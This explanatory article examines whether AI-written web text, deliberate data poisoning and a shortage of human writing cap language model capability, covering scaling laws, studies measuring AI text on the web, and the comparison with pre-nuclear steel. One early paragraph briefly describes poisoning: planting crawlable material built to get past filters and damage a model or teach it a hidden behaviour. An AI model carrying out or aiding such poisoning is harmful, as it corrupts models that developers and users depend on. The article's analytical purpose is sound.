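# Is degraded internet data putting a ceiling on AI capability?

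## The claim, and how language models get their data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in a text. Developers run trillions of words through a model, most of them written by people, and adjust it until it predicts well. Much of that text comes from the public web. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have published more and more machine-written text on the web, and developers collect some of it to train new models. Some researchers, columnists and executives conclude that AI systems have stopped improving, or soon will, because the text they learn from is deteriorating or running out.

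### The claim and its three causes

The strongest form of the argument is that models have improved mainly by learning from more human text, and developers have already collected most of the human text worth having. New text on the web is increasingly machine-written, full of errors and sameness that the next model learns, and attackers have planted some of it. Developers cannot reliably tell the bad text from the good. On this view, each new model therefore learns from worse data than the last, and no amount of computing power can compensate.

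The claim covers three separate causes: AI-generated text on the web, deliberate poisoning of training data, and a shortage of human-written text. Most people who make the claim have only one or two in mind.

AI-generated text gets the most attention. In March 2026, the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, published a post titled "Model Collapse Is Already Happening, We Just Pretend It Isn't". Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in models trained on the output of earlier models. The passage that Mind Matters quoted from the post describes text that reads well on the surface but carries less information per sentence. The technology columnist Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols wrote much the same in a May 2025 column that Slashdot excerpted, adding that he seemed to be the only one to say so. Gulf News' *How AI cannibalism could affect ChatGPT and other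 AI tools* gives as a symptom that AI search tools return figures that only loosely match company filings. This is weak evidence, because a search tool fetches pages when the user asks a question, so a bad page can spoil the answer of a sound model.

The scientific support for the claim comes largely from Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2024), who found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects. Ilia Shumailov told Scientific American, in *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models*, that the effect was certainly already present in models more complicated than the small ones he had tested. His co-author Yarin Gal was less alarmed, and in Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT* he called collapse an important consideration but not the imminent disaster portrayed in some news coverage.

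In the strict sense, data poisoning means deliberately placing material where crawlers will find it, in order to change or damage the model trained on it. The "poison" in Scientific American's headline is ordinary AI text, which nobody published to do harm. An attacker can study a filter and write text that gets past it, which the owner of a content farm isn't trying to do.

The shortage argument would hold even if every page on the web were honest and written by a person. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in a livestream that AI training had exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge", according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, made a more careful version of the argument in 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* (roughly, "With nothing left to learn, will AI stop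 needing people?"). He said that models have already trained on most of the public web, and that each further batch of text, now diluted with duplicates and reworked material, adds sharply less. Planet Earth and Beyond's *AI Is Eating Its Own Tail* adds that AI summaries in search results keep readers away from the sites that publish human writing, so those sites lose the income that pays for more of it.

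Some of these speakers have a financial interest in the claim. Jacek Gralak, director for AI at the Polish software company Transition Technologies PSC, pointed out in Parkiet's *Naukowcy alarmują* that sellers of traditional software gain when customers think poorly of AI, while AI companies and their investors can use talk of a limit to AI progress to justify large funding rounds for new designs. These interests don't make the claim false, but they are a reason to judge it by measurements rather than by who is alarmed.

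### From web crawl to finished model

A developer starts with a crawl, in which software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated scans of the web. The raw data is poor, full of menus, spam, broken pages and duplicates, so the next stage is curation, in which developers filter out the junk and extra copies. The text that remains is the corpus used for training. Aaron Snoswell, of the GenAI Lab at Queensland University of Technology, reports an industry insider's remark that developers sometimes discard as much as 90% of what they collect. One insider's remark is weak evidence for a specific number, but the corpus clearly differs from the web that people read.

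Software then splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or parts of words and are on average a little shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and much of its skill by repeating this process over trillions of tokens.

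*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists how much of the training text for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, came from each source. General web pages made up 45%, and C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl, made up another 10%. Books supplied 30%, news 10%, computer code from GitHub 4% and Wikipedia 1%. Chinchilla is four years old, and developers of leading models now seldom publish such a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much the proportions have changed.

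Post-training, the last stage, doesn't require new text from the web. People write examples of good answers, or compare the model's answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones people wrote or preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. If the task is a mathematics problem or code, a program can check the result.

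Post-training is still affected by the web's problems. It starts from the pretrained model and inherits its weaknesses, and the people developers pay for data can submit AI-generated text. Researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne asked workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. About a third of the summaries showed signs of ChatGPT, according to Scientific American. The sample was only 46 summaries, and summarising is a task that people are especially likely to give to a chatbot.

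### What more data buys

Whether a smaller or poorer supply of text matters much depends on how performance responds to data. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the best-known answer. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the results, a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants.

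- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Human text is not fully predictable: many words can follow "she ordered a".
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. It shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from having trained for a limited time on a limited sample of text. It shrinks as D grows.

The values published in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, but they need correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that these constants fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made the fit worse. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For a model of Chinchilla's size, 70 billion parameters, the two sets of constants give the following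 results.

| Training tokens | Data term, 2022 constants | Predicted loss | Data term, 2024 constants | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 trillion | 0.251 | 2.02 | 0.132 | 2.03 |
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.94 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 14 trillion | 0.086 | 1.86 | 0.032 | 1.93 |
| 140 trillion | 0.045 | 1.82 | 0.014 | 1.91 |

A loss of 1.94 means the model gives the true next token a probability of about one in seven, on a geometric average. With the 2022 constants, going from 1.4 to 14 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.08, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.04. With the corrected constants, the reductions are 0.04 and then 0.02. More data always lowers the loss, but each tenfold increase lowers it by about half as much as the one before, even when the data is perfectly clean.

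If the supply of text stopped at 1.4 trillion tokens while models kept growing, the formula's size term would shrink towards zero but its data term would stay the same. With the 2022 constants, no model, however large, would get below a loss of about 1.85. The formula doesn't measure the quality of text, because D counts tokens regardless of who wrote them. Worse text would have to be represented by worse constants or a smaller effective D.

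Data first looked scarce because of the advice that Hoffmann and colleagues drew from their fit. Training compute, the total amount of calculation, is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade model size (N) against tokens (D). Earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on size, with only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and tokens should grow equally, which means ten times the tokens for a hundred times the compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute as Gopher, an older model four times its size trained on 300 billion. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. Their methods gave different estimates of how many tokens a trillion-parameter model should have, including 26.5 trillion and 94.1 trillion.

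The equal-growth rule has held up better than the estimates published with it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why. The best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), which is close to zero when the two exponents are close, so the ratio barely changes. Besiroglu and colleagues put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the 2022 constants implied about 70. They also noted that the original confidence interval was so narrow that it would have required some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reanalyzed the same graph, confirmed the equal growth and found an interval more than forty times wider than the published one.

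Developers have gone well past the 2022 rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that the rule minimises the cost of training, but a company with many users also pays each time the model answers, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. This practice raises the demand for text above what the rule implies.

Another revision of the law accounts for repeated data. The original experiments assumed there was enough text that the model never trained on the same token twice. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) restates the law for limited data, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the revised form, which replaces N and D with effective quantities. A repeated token still counts, but for less each time.

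The scaling law describes the training runs behind it well, but it is a much less reliable guide to where improvement ends. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for all the versions of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, these versions differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

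### What "ceiling" could mean

People use "capability" to mean success at tasks such as writing code or answering questions. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* calls loss an imperfect proxy for it. A ceiling on AI capability should therefore show up in task performance, where "ceiling" could mean three different things.

If capability stopped rising, the evidence would be several successive models, each trained with more compute than the last, that do no better on tests with room left for improvement. Flat scores on a test where models already score near 100% wouldn't count, because those scores can barely rise even if capability does.

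Capability could rise more slowly. Showing this would require measuring many models on a common scale over many years and finding that the rate of gain fell below the earlier trend and stayed there.

Degraded data could instead make each gain in capability cost more. ITPro's *What is model collapse and why is it a risk* describes developers having to run ever more expensive training to keep improving their models. Yunzhen Feng of New York University told Communications of the ACM that a developer who naively mixes real and synthetic data can still reach similar performance, but needs much more data and so more compute and money. This kind of ceiling can be hard to see, because capability can rise as fast as ever while budgets grow. Rising costs are also hard to attribute to bad data, because the table above shows that each gain costs more than the last even with clean data. Costs that rise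 faster than a scaling law fitted to clean text predicts would point to bad data.

To test directly whether degraded text caused any slowdown, researchers can train the same model with the same compute on an older corpus and on a newer one. If the newer corpus produces a worse model, degraded text is a plausible cause; otherwise, the slowdown has some other cause.

### The links in the chain

For AI text to put a ceiling on capability, all of the following have to be true.

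1. AI text makes up a large share of what the web now adds.
2. Enough of it gets through curation and into the corpus.
3. At the proportion it reaches there, it makes the model worse.
4. Developers cannot make good the damage with older text, better filters, data generated on purpose or more post-training.
5. The damage is large enough to show in measured capability.

For poisoning to limit AI capability, attackers must first get material onto pages that crawlers collect. The material must then survive curation and lower the model's general ability, rather than only teach it one hidden behaviour. Developers must also fail to find the material or train away its effects.

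For a data shortage to cap AI capability, demand for human text has to overtake the usable supply, and repeating text, synthetic data and other sources have to be unable to fill the gap. Post-training must also be unable to offset the resulting stall in pretraining.

If one step in the argument for a cause is false, that argument fails, but the arguments for the other two can still hold. The causes do affect one another. A developer who filters aggressively against AI text and planted pages ends up with fewer tokens, and one who is short of tokens has a reason to filter less.

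## How much of the web is written by AI

The argument about AI text depends on machines writing a large share of new web content, and they do. The best estimates put AI text on about a quarter of web pages with a reasonable amount of writing, and on between a third and a half of new pages. Some forecasts were much higher. A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

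Published figures for AI-written web content range from 10% to 74%, mostly because researchers counted different things. The figures can't be compared without their definitions.

### The main measurements

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2019 and August 2026. It included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, and counted a page as AI text if a language model had written or edited it. It estimates that AI text made up 23.6% of all such pages in August 2026, and 32.8% of those in English. The AI share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

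The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and got a much lower estimate. The researchers drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots and ran them through Open Pangram, a freely available detector from the company Pangram. It flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, it flagged 35%.

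By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT, according to *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The study looked only at new sites. It drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive for August 2022 to May 2025 and ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph in the earliest saved copy of each page.

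*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl. It counted an article as AI-written if a machine had generated most of the text. The AI-written share of new articles reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two years, then stayed near 50% from early 2025 to early 2026. Graphite's researchers suspect that the share levelled off because publishers found that AI-written articles do badly in search results.

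The highest figure comes from Ahrefs, which sells marketing software. Law (2025) reported in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* that 74.2% of 900,000 pages created in April 2025 contained some AI text. Ahrefs used its own detector, which it was about to release to customers. Gandon (2026) relayed the breakdown in a message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list: 2.5% of the pages were purely AI, 25.8% purely human and 71.7% a mixture.

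| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 23.6% (English only: 32.8%) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Substantially written or edited | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages from after ChatGPT's release | Substantially written or edited | 35% |
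| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI | 49.9% |
| Law | New pages, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74.2% |

### New pages, old pages and mixed pages

Any snapshot of the web includes many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, which lowers the overall share of AI writing. Within a single sample, Pew Research Center's figure is 10% for all pages but 35% for recent ones. The 35% needs some caution because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew notes in its methodology that they are not a random subset of the web.

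Pew also points out that its 35% matches the figure from Dolezal and colleagues, but the match is partly luck. Dolezal and colleagues measured the sites that appeared in a given month, while Pew's figure covers everything dated from December 2022 to July 2026, including the early months when AI text was rare. Dolezal and colleagues also took one page per site, so a dog groomer's website counts as much as a national newspaper's.

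Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has levelled off, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the AI share of English-only pages sped up from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year. The share across the whole web can keep rising after the share of new articles levels off, because new pages gradually replace old ones. But if half of new pages were AI text and pages turned over at a steady pace, growth would slow as the overall share approached 50%. The faster growth therefore probably means that AI text is still spreading on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as shop and company pages, or that site owners are rewriting existing pages with chatbots.

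The Ahrefs figure is so high because it includes any page with some AI text, and many pages now mix human and AI writing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) likewise reports that many articles are no longer purely one or the other. How a page used AI matters for training, because a page whose owner had a chatbot tidy the grammar still carries that person's facts and opinions, whereas a page that a chatbot wrote from a one-line prompt mostly repeats what the model had already learned.

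### How detectors work and how often they are wrong

Pangram's detectors are language models trained on labelled examples to classify text as human or machine-written by patterns of wording. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). Researchers choose the score at which a page counts as AI text, and Pew chose 0.2.

Visokay and colleagues used Binoculars alongside Open Pangram on English pages. Binoculars needs no labelled examples. Chatbots write with words that a language model rates as probable, so another language model can usually predict their text easily. Binoculars measures how hard a text is for one model to predict, then divides by the difficulty expected in that context, which it calculates by comparing two models' predictions. Without the division, AI text on an unusual topic would look human.

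Visokay and colleagues measured specificity, the share of human pages that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, on pages from before 2022. The web then had so little AI text that almost every flag had to be a mistake. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates rather than prose caused many of them. The researchers measured sensitivity, the share of AI pages that a detector flags, on text they knew to be machine-written. Open Pangram caught 72% of it in a large English test set but only 36% in other languages.

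Other tests gave much better results. Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram's commercial detector made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words. Graphite reports that the three detectors it tested wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed under 2% of articles its researchers generated with recent models. However, Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had reworked. Detectors can disagree sharply on text that people and models produce together. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged 94% of essays and scientific texts written this way, while Binoculars flagged 34%.

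Anyone who knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity can correct the raw count. The flagged pages are the AI pages that the detector catches plus the human pages that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

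If 300 of 1,000 pages are AI text, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.955 flags 216 of the AI pages and about 32 of the 700 human ones, 248 in all, or 24.8%. The formula corrects this to (0.248 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.203 / 0.675, or 30%, which is the true share. The correction can also lower a figure: if the same detector flagged 10% of pages, the true share would be about 8%, because false alarms outnumber misses when AI text is rare.

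With a weak detector, a small difference in its error rate can greatly change the estimated share of AI text. Suppose a detector catches 36% of AI-written pages and flags 7% of all pages. The true share of AI-written pages is 17% if the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, but 12% if it wrongly flags 3%. This is why estimates for other languages are less certain than those for English. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 17.0% of pages without any English contained AI text, but reasonable changes to their statistical model gave estimates from 13.3% to 18.4%.

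Their model uses the same logic as the formula but estimates the error rates and the true shares together, separately for different kinds of page. It also lets the error rates change once, after 2021, because detectors are now run on text from newer AI models and on different pages. Versions that allow this change put the overall figure for August 2026 between 22.3% and 24.2%. When the researchers let specificity drift from one snapshot to the next in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. The data alone cannot show whether a rise in flags comes from more AI text or more mistakes on human text. Binoculars helped little because it did hardly better than chance on real web pages. About a quarter is still the best estimate available, but the published range of 22.9% to 24.4% is too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty.

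Pew's 10% is far below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues give for English-only pages, and the choice of pages explains more of the gap than detector error does. Visokay and colleagues dropped the 42% of captures that had too little text, and they calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English-language captures. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, which implies a specificity near 0.99. With that specificity and a sensitivity of 0.72, the formula would raise Pew's figure only to about 13%. The remaining difference may come from the score each team used as its cut-off and from how it extracted the text.

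Four of the five research teams used a Pangram detector, so their similar results are weaker evidence than if they had used separate methods. Pangram also gave several of the teams free use of its detectors or a research grant, though Visokay and colleagues and Dolezal and colleagues both state that it had no say in their research. Pew's word counts provide a partial check that doesn't rely on a detector. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 11.2 in the first half of 2026, and sentences of the type "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Some of these increases may come from people picking up chatbots' habits, but they are consistent with a large increase in AI text.

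### Where AI text sits

AI text is much more common on some parts of the web than on others. Visokay and colleagues give the following estimates for August 2026.

| Kind of page | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
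| On the least central sites | 27.5% |

Centrality here means PageRank, a score based on how many sites link to a site and how widely linked those sites are. The most central tier holds only 0.001% of domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, the European Union and Harvard. The two least central tiers hold 99% of domains, mostly small businesses, local groups and personal sites, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The gap is nearly the same between pages of similar language, length and domain type.

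AI text has grown in every tier since December 2021, not only on obscure sites. The two least central tiers account for 78.8% of the growth, which is only somewhat more than their 70.5% share of pages.

Pew found lower rates but the same order in 2026, when its detector flagged about 9% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, in which Jenna Russell and colleagues found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local papers. A corpus that draws heavily on universities, governments and well-known publishers therefore contains a smaller share of AI text than the web average.

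None of these figures covers the whole internet. Common Crawl misses pages behind logins, content inside apps, and sites that block crawlers, so it leaves out much of social media. Detectors also work poorly on very short texts, so individual posts and comments aren't counted.

### What AI text has done to writing on the web

Even plentiful AI text could do little harm to the next model if it were as varied and accurate as human writing. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about AI text. For each fear, they chose a measure, calculated it for every monthly sample and checked whether it correlated with that month's share of AI text. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none. They treated a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

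| Fear | Measure | Correlation with AI text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Artificially cheerful tone | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| More false statements | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Fewer links to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| More words, less content | How far the text compresses | −0.02 | 0.89 |
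| One uniform style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The researchers found evidence for only the first two fears. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. The public is more pessimistic. A majority of the 853 American adults surveyed agreed with each of the six statements, and 83% agreed that individual writing styles were giving way to a generic voice.

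The similarity result matters most for model collapse, because less varied text gives a model less variety to learn from. The size of the difference is harder to judge, because two randomly chosen pages of either kind had very little in common. AI pages averaged 0.070 and other pages 0.053 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The comparison across months also cannot show that AI text caused the change, since anything else that grew steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with the change.

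The four fears that the tests did not support may still be true. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 in size to be statistically significant, so the tests could easily have missed a modest loss of stylistic variety. The accuracy test was even weaker because it covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each article, and 50 paid annotators each checked the claims from five articles. Such a small sample could reveal a large rise in false claims but not a gradual one.

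### From pages to training tokens

Dolezal and colleagues conclude that models trained on current web crawls will inevitably learn from data that is to a large extent AI-generated. A count of pages cannot establish that, because developers train on tokens, and the number of words on a page can vary from 80 to 8,000.

Longer pages are more likely to contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues found it on 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words but on only 15.2% of pages with fewer than 150. If short, medium and long pages average 100, 220 and 1,000 words, and AI pages are as long as human ones within each group, AI pages would contain about 28% of the words in the August 2026 snapshot, compared with 23.6% of the pages.

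Mixed authorship inflates estimates of how much of the web is written by AI, because a page can count as AI text when a person wrote most of the words. In a test on co-written documents, Pangram's detectors flagged at least a quarter of those in which a model had written less than a quarter of the tokens.

The age of the data makes a bigger difference. Developers can use old snapshots as well as new ones. If the share of AI text grew linearly between the dates that Visokay and colleagues report, only about 6% of the pages in an equal mixture of snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026 would contain AI text.

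A corpus also includes sources other than web pages, which supplied only 55% of Chinchilla's training data. In a corpus with the same proportions and no AI text in its other sources, about 15% of tokens would come from AI pages if all the web text came from the August 2026 snapshot, and about 3% if it came from the equal mixture. Both figures are for text before curation, which can change the proportions.

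## The comparison with steel made before nuclear tests

Web snapshots from before ChatGPT contain very little AI text, and some people now value them the way physicists once valued old steel. Steel made before the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, is called "low-background" because it gives off less radiation than steel made in the following decades. In the comparison, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the bomb, AI text is the fallout and older text is the clean steel. The comparison shows clearly why a cut-off date is useful, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the contamination does and who can still get clean text.

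### How fallout got into steel

Steelmakers turn pig iron into steel by blowing gas into the molten metal, which burns off carbon. The Bessemer process, which dates from 1856, used ordinary air. By the middle of the 20th century many steelworks had switched to pure oxygen, but it also came from the atmosphere, so radioactive particles in the air could still end up in the steel. After the first nuclear test, governments carried out hundreds more above ground, as Quartz's *The search for a clean slate* recounts, and the air everywhere became slightly more radioactive. One of the contaminants was cobalt-60, a radioactive form of cobalt. Some steelmakers added more by putting it in furnace linings to track wear.

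The radiation was far too weak to harm anyone, but it interfered with instruments that count radioactive decays, because the instrument's own metal added to the count. An operator can measure and subtract the average background, but not its random variation, which is roughly the square root of the count. A background of 100 counts an hour varies by about 10 and a background of 400 by about 20, so four times the background doubles the smallest signal the instrument can detect. Builders used old steel for Geiger counters, particle detectors and whole-body counters, which measure the radioactivity inside a person. At Rocky Flats, an American nuclear weapons plant, the body-counting room was built entirely from steel made before the Second World War.

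A well-known source was the German fleet at Scapa Flow in Orkney, where Admiral Ludwig von Reuter had his crews sink about 50 ships in 1919 to keep them from the British. Old steel also survives on land in bridges, industrial machinery and railway equipment, according to the podcast Everything Everywhere's *Low Background Steel*. It was never very scarce. Lab News' *Epochs of contamination* points out that scientists needed little of it, that one battleship could make a great many Geiger counters, and that the price reflected how hard the steel was to retrieve.

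The contamination faded after the Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most above-ground testing in 1963. At its peak, nuclear testing added 0.11 millisieverts a year to a natural radiation dose of 2.40, or about 5%, according to the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation. The particles then settled out of the air and decayed. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years. By 2008 the extra dose had fallen to 0.005 millisieverts a year. New steel is now clean enough for most instruments that once needed steel made before the tests.

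A few experiments need materials cleaner than any ordinary steel, old or new, and physicists now make some of these materials instead of salvaging them. McDonald Institute's *Low background techniques* describes NEWS-G, a search for dark matter that uses lead from a Roman shipwreck as a shield. The reason for using old lead is natural radioactivity, not nuclear tests. Freshly refined lead contains naturally occurring lead-210, which has a half-life of 22 years and has long since decayed in Roman lead. The experiment will also use new copper that its builders grow electrically to reach the purity they need. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Creating Quiet Cables for Rare Physics Events* (2023) likewise reports on newly made copper cables with extremely low radioactivity.

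### How the comparison reached AI

The comparison appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when a user of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, asked on 21 December 2022 whether AI had ended the internet's "low background radiation" era. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, registered a website called Low-background Steel, which links to collections of material from before the spread of AI text. The same year, Scientific American suggested that data free of AI text might be the machine-learning engineer's equivalent of prewar steel in a Geiger counter. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) credits Graham-Cumming's posts with the comparison and suggests that pre-AI content could become the media's most valuable asset.

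A feature in the technology site The Register brought the comparison to a wider audience in June 2025. It quoted Maurice Chiodo, who studies the ethics of mathematical technologies at the University of Cambridge. According to Landymore's *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet*, Chiodo said that data from before 2022 has minimal contamination, if any, and that everything after that date is "dirty". He said it wasn't clear how much of a problem model collapse would be, but that if it did become one, cleaning the data would be "prohibitively expensive, probably impossible".

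The 2022 boundary is less sharp than the 1945 boundary for steel. Spam software and machine translation were putting machine-written text online long before then, and OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, in 2020. But a 2022 cut-off excludes nearly all the text that worries Chiodo, and a developer can apply it without having to detect machine-written text.

### What the old archives contain and lack

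Common Crawl is the most important store for model developers. Its archive goes back to 2008 and gains a new snapshot roughly once a month, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Common Crawl says it holds more than 300 billion pages, a figure cited in Heffernan's *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type*, a warning from a company that sells private AI systems. Heffernan also cites OpenAI's description of GPT-3's training data, 60% of which was drawn from 41 monthly crawls from 2016 to 2019. Those crawls supplied 410 billion tokens after filtering, and anyone with enough storage can still download them.

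The archives have gaps that nobody can fill. If no crawler saved a page before its owner changed or deleted it, the text may be gone. GZERO Media's *No, the internet isn't forever, and that's a bad thing* cites a Pew study that found nearly 40% of the web pages available in 2013 no longer existed about a decade later.

A more serious limitation is that old text contains no information about later events. In an extreme example, Hayk Grigorian, a student at Muhlenberg College in Pennsylvania, trained a hobby model called TimeCapsuleLLM only on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, he prompted it to continue a sentence about 1834, and it described street protests and the policies of Lord Palmerston, then foreign secretary. Much of its other output was incoherent, as expected from a model trained on 90 gigabytes of text.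 A model trained on the web up to 2022 would be far more capable, but it would have no information about later elections, court rulings, medicines or programming tools.

Text free of AI writing can also be wrong. Matthew Magnani of the University of Maine and Jon Clindaniel of the University of Chicago asked GPT-3.5 to describe the daily life of Neanderthals, running each of four prompts a hundred times. OpenAI had trained that model on text from before ChatGPT's release, yet its accounts relied on outdated science and missed much of the variety that modern research describes, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Is Rewriting History*. The researchers blame the sources available to the model, which filtering out AI text would not have improved.

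A developer could train on old text and let the model search the web for anything recent. That keeps AI text out of the training data, but the model may still read it while answering a question. Alternatively, the developer could add newer text to the old archive, and the proportion of AI text would then depend on how much they add.

### The argument about competition

Chiodo's concern is partly about who owns the clean data. *Legal Aspects of Access to Human-Generated Data and Other Essential Inputs for AI Training*, a 2024 paper he co-wrote, argues that companies that collected web data before 2022 are almost guaranteed clean training sets. A company that starts later gets worse data the longer it waits, and it can't simply select pages by date, because anyone can change a date stamp. Unlike a shortage of chips or staff, this disadvantage might be impossible to overcome with money, since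 the owners of clean data may refuse to sell. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, gives a shorter account of the argument.

They identify two further advantages for established companies. Those that run email, messaging, grammar-checking or photo-storage services hold private material from before 2022. Established chatbot companies have millions of users who rate answers, which helps in post-training. A newcomer needs a good model to attract the users who would help improve it. The leading companies' products also generate much of the text that contaminates the web for everyone else.

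Burden and colleagues think European competition law offers little help. To force a company to share data, a rival would have to prove that the company dominates its market, that its refusal shuts out competitors and that it has no good reason to refuse. Germany created a rule for data access in 2021, but it has not yet proved effective. They therefore propose new duties to share clean data in return for reasonable payment, and a trustee to store the remaining data from before 2022 and any clean text it can still collect. They acknowledge that such a store would threaten privacy and could do catastrophic harm if someone hacked or deliberately contaminated it.

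Common Crawl, a public web archive, is the main reason to doubt that newcomers are shut out. It gives them the same snapshots that OpenAI used for GPT-3, and it records when it captured each page, so a false date on the page doesn't matter. Books printed before 2022 are also still for sale. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer founded in 2023, released a model in January 2025 that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Its success shows that a company can start after 2022 and catch up, though one case doesn't prove that entry is easy.

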